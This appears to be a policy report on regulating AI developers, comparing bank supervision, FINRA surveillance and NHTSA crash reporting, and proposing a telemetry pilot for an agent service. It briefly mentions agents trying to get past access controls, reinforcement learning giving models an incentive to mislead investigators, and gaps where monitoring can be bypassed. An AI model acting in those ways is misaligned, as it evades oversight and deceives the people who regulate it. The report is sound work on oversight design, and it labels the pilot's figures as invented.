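Bank and nuclear supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Financial supervisors can also require employees to conduct business on company email and phones, so they have a record to examine. A supervisor of AI companies might ask for models' written reasoning, logs of their outputs, or the "helpful-only" versions that companies use in testing. The supervisor would normally start with the company's process for managing risk and investigate further if something looked wrong, for instance by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result.

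This takes a lot of people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for five AI developers would total 75 to 100 people, two to three times the 36 who reportedly worked in one unit of the EU's AI Office in July. Advocates consider this affordable because only a handful of American companies work at the frontier and fees on them could cover the cost.

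### Curated information and capture

Even 20 supervisors can't read everything a large company produces, so they rely on its staff to prepare summaries and run searches. Employees can also avoid leaving a record of a conversation by having it in person.

Bernard Madoff's fraud shows the danger of relying on a firm's own account of its activities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) carried out three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's business before the fraud collapsed. Staff questioned Madoff and studied the firm's records, but they never checked with an independent party to confirm the trades, which had not taken place.

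Supervision also makes regulatory capture more likely. Capture means that officials come to serve the companies they oversee at the public's expense, perhaps because they hope for a well-paid job there or because they have absorbed the outlook of the people they meet every week. Supervisors use wide discretion, mostly in private, so outsiders may not notice. Peter Wills, who has argued for supervising AI developers, suggests several safeguards:

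- moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years;
- making them wait several years before they can work for a company they supervised;
- examining the same question at several companies at once;
- dividing the work among agencies with overlapping responsibilities.

Rotation would be costly in AI, where it may take an official a year or more to understand one company's systems.

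Advocates reply that every other method depends even more on what the company chooses to show. Incident reports do depend on that choice, but a recorder that the regulator tests itself depends on it less, because it gives supervisors a record that the company didn't select. Supervisors can also notice when the recorder measures the wrong thing. A permanent log of each reading and the official's response would make it harder for a captured official to ignore a bad reading.

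### Software and investigators in the stock market

American securities regulators combine automated data with human investigation. Brokers and exchanges report orders, cancellations and trades in listed shares and options to a shared database, generally by the next morning. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), uses software to look for patterns such as a trader placing large orders and cancelling them to move the price.

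Suppose three people in one town buy shares in a small company two days before a takeover bid raises the price by 40%. Surveillance software can flag the purchases, but it can't show whether the buyers had inside information or were lucky. FINRA's analysts ask the companies involved who knew about the bid and when, then ask those insiders whether they recognise the buyers' names. If one buyer is an insider's brother-in-law, FINRA can refer the case to the SEC, which can subpoena phone and bank records from people outside the brokerage industry.

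An AI regulator could divide the work in a similar way, with software picking out unusual runs and investigators asking about them. But its job would be harder. Share trades have a standard form and are reported by more than one party, so officials can look for records that don't match, whereas the owner of a server that an agent contacts usually reports nothing. Invented trades, such as Madoff's, also don't appear in market data, so an investigator has to notice that they are missing, just as an AI inspector would have to notice a machine that runs agents without a recorder.

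### Crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. The requirement also covers cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible. These are incident reports, but the companies often learn of crashes from data that the cars send automatically.

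A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how such a report can mislead. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day, but its written report the same day and a second report on 11 October both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in writing on 3 November, according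 to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It paid a $1.5 million civil penalty in the settlement, and later admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Within a day of the crash, NHTSA therefore had an accurate recording and a misleading account of it. With only the written reports, it would have had no sign of the dragging for a month. But NHTSA could find the omission from the recording only if somebody watched it to the end and compared it with the report.

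The settlement added something closer to supervision by requiring Cruise to meet officials and report its mileage, software updates, known traffic violations and safety measures every 90 days. NHTSA's separate defect investigation also produced information that crash reports would not have contained. According to NHTSA, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved collisions. The agency closed that investigation after Cruise stopped operating.

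### The crash-reporting rules now in force

NHTSA relaxed the deadlines in June 2025. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), apply if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

| Result of the crash | Self-driving car | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
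| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only lesser property damage | Monthly report in some cases | No report |

Consumer Reports objected to the gap in the second row, which the 2025 change created.

The five days start when the company receives "notice", which includes information from any source, even a lawsuit or news story the company hasn't verified. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI could not have spent 29 days investigating the Medicare breach before telling anyone.

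The 30-second window also gives companies less room to decide which crashes count. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter that Tesla's own safety figures count a crash only if its system was on within the last five seconds. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash in which the driver grabbed the wheel ten seconds earlier because the car was behaving dangerously, but NHTSA's window would cover it.

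Incident reports depend on what companies know. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than its rivals because it learns of more of them. Companies don't have to report mileage, so the totals can't show which company's cars crash most often per mile.

Automatic data collection can also fail. In August, Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla had filed some crash reports "several months or more" late. The company blamed a data-collection problem that it had since fixed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) followed in October with questions about more than 100 reports. Officials asked for a list of every outage that might have delayed the data and a description of the software that searches for reportable crashes. They also asked why Tesla had not reported a fatal crash that a newspaper had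 covered.

In another Tesla case, crash reports prompted an investigation, which then showed that the reports were incomplete. Four reported crashes in poor visibility led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into about 2.4 million cars with the company's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. By March 2026 investigators had identified nine incidents, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), and Tesla's answers to their questions had revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

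Reporting costs the companies little. NHTSA expects 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, each taking about two hours and costing about $250, for a total of $2.4 million. It rejected proposals to add near misses, mileage and independent verification. It argued that verification would delay the reports and that officials can request mileage when they investigate.

That is reasonable for cars, because crashes also leave police reports, injured people and news stories. AI incidents often leave much less outside evidence, so verification and near misses matter more. But requiring a written report of every near miss could overwhelm a regulator. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, recommend starting with mandatory reports for narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports for the rest. Telemetry could automatically count some of the near misses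 that go unreported, such as agents' failed attempts to get past access controls.

The cost of written reports may also fall. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI systems will increasingly monitor for incidents and prepare the disclosures themselves. But Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, can give the model an incentive to mislead investigators. This is another reason to collect telemetry from the software around the model.

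### Audits under the White House Accord

Audits are about to become more common in American AI companies because six of them signed a voluntary accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September 2026. The accord also covers protection against AI gaining unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board as well.

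The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

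Auditors could check things that telemetry can't, such as whether the approved list of servers is sensible, whether the inventory includes every machine that runs agents and whether anyone acts on alerts. But companies can prepare for an audit. Berkshire Power's monitors passed their audits because staff reset them beforehand. Telemetry would help by covering the months between visits. If a company told its auditor that a safeguard had run throughout January, the auditor could check that claim against the uptime readings.

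Each company will hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the tests and receiving the results directly. In October, the administration's AI task force also told developers to report incidents and rogue behaviour (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### Whistleblower channels

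An employee may know things that an auditor might never discover, such as that a manager ordered a change to an alert threshold before a test. California's SB 53 protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report serious dangers to the authorities. The law also requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office has run its own confidential channel since November 2025.

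SB 53's specific protections don't cover everyone who might see a problem. An engineer who maintains network equipment but has no formal role in safety may notice traffic that bypasses the recorder. That engineer may have to rely on general whistleblower law, which is less clear about dangers that break no rule.

Telemetry makes an insider's claim easier to check. If an employee says that someone raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 on a particular night, officials can look for a change in the recorder's settings. Without such a record, they may have only the employee's account and the company's to compare.

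Regulators could also pay for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. Similar payments might matter in AI, where an employee who speaks up could lose a well-paid job and valuable shares.

### Where telemetry cannot reach

A regulator can put a recorder in a developer's data centre, but not in every computer that runs an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. Once someone runs such a model on private hardware, the developer normally receives no data about its use and has nothing to report. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that open-weight models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Regulators would get no telemetry from a criminal who released such a worm, because the criminal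 would not install a recorder.

Crash reporting has a milder version of this problem. A company that runs its own self-driving taxis usually knows at once when one crashes, but the maker of a privately owned car may never hear about a crash unless the owner calls. AI companies that host their own models resemble the taxi company.

Small deployers are also hard to cover, because many of them have no security team. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloads were of tools for unconstrained environments. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute miss agents built on smaller models. Matias and Zhang would instead judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates, and extend incident reporting across the whole supply chain. A simple online form for victims and small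 businesses would probably achieve more than a direct feed.

Foreign providers are a third gap. A country can make telemetry a condition of selling an AI service there, but it can't easily inspect a recorder in another country's data centre. It has even less power over a company that sells nothing there but whose agents reach the country's computers over the internet. Australia was in roughly this position during the Medicare breach. The practical remedies are agreements between regulators to share warnings, and better logs on the computers that agents might reach.

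### A pilot for one agent service

A government could start with one large service whose business customers give agents a list of approved servers, as in the case of 3 March. The pilot would measure four things, none of which requires reading users' conversations:

- the number of agent runs, so that officials can interpret the other figures;
- connections to servers outside the customer's approved list;
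- changes to agents' permissions during a run;
- the number of seconds for which the recorder was down.

The lengths and thresholds below are invented, as are all the other figures in this plan.

| Stage | Length | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 3 months | The regulator and company agree definitions, install the recorder and publish the criteria for expanding or stopping |
| Shadow period | 6 months | Readings reach the regulator, but can't lead to penalties |
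| Live period | 6 months | Officials follow a response ladder, with penalties only for missing or false data |
| Decision | 1 month | An independent evaluator compares the results with the published criteria |

The shadow period lets both sides find bad definitions and false alarms before these errors have consequences. Officials should still warn the victim of a real intrusion immediately.

Each month, the regulator would also run 200 seeded test connections, or 1,200 over the shadow period. If the recorder recorded 1,140 of them, its capture rate would be 95%. The margin of error would be a little over one percentage point, assuming the misses were independent.

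For the outside cross-check, 20 volunteer organisations would record visits by the service's agents to any of their servers that were not on the customers' lists. The agents would need to identify themselves so the organisations could recognise them. After the month's records were sealed, officials would look for each visit in the company's log and check that the recorder had counted it. The company would not know beforehand which organisations were taking part, so it couldn't treat their servers differently.

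The company would continue to file incident reports. At the end, the evaluator would list the known events from the telemetry feed, the reports, inspections, insiders and victims, and note which source revealed each one first. This would show what telemetry added, at least for events that somebody discovered.

| Criterion | Expand if | Stop or redesign if |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test connections that the recorder caught | At least 95% | Under 80%, even after one attempt to fix it |
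| Outside organisations' visits that appear in the feed | At least 90% | Under 70% |
| Recorder downtime | Under 0.1%, or about 43 minutes a month | Over 1%, or about 7 hours a month |
| Readings that need a person to investigate | Under 10 a day | Over 50 a day |
| Real problems that the feed revealed first | At least three | None, while other sources revealed several that it should have caught |
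| Privacy and security | No serious breach | Any conversation content in the feed, or a serious leak |

If each reading takes half an hour, 10 a day would take one official five hours, and 50 would take more than three eight-hour shifts. Results that fall between the two columns would justify another six months at the same size, after repairs.

The fifth criterion needs the most care because, if neither the feed nor anyone else found a real problem, the agents may have behaved well or every method may have missed the same thing. The evaluator should then recommend keeping the pilot at its current size and sending inspectors to look for activity the recorder doesn't cover.
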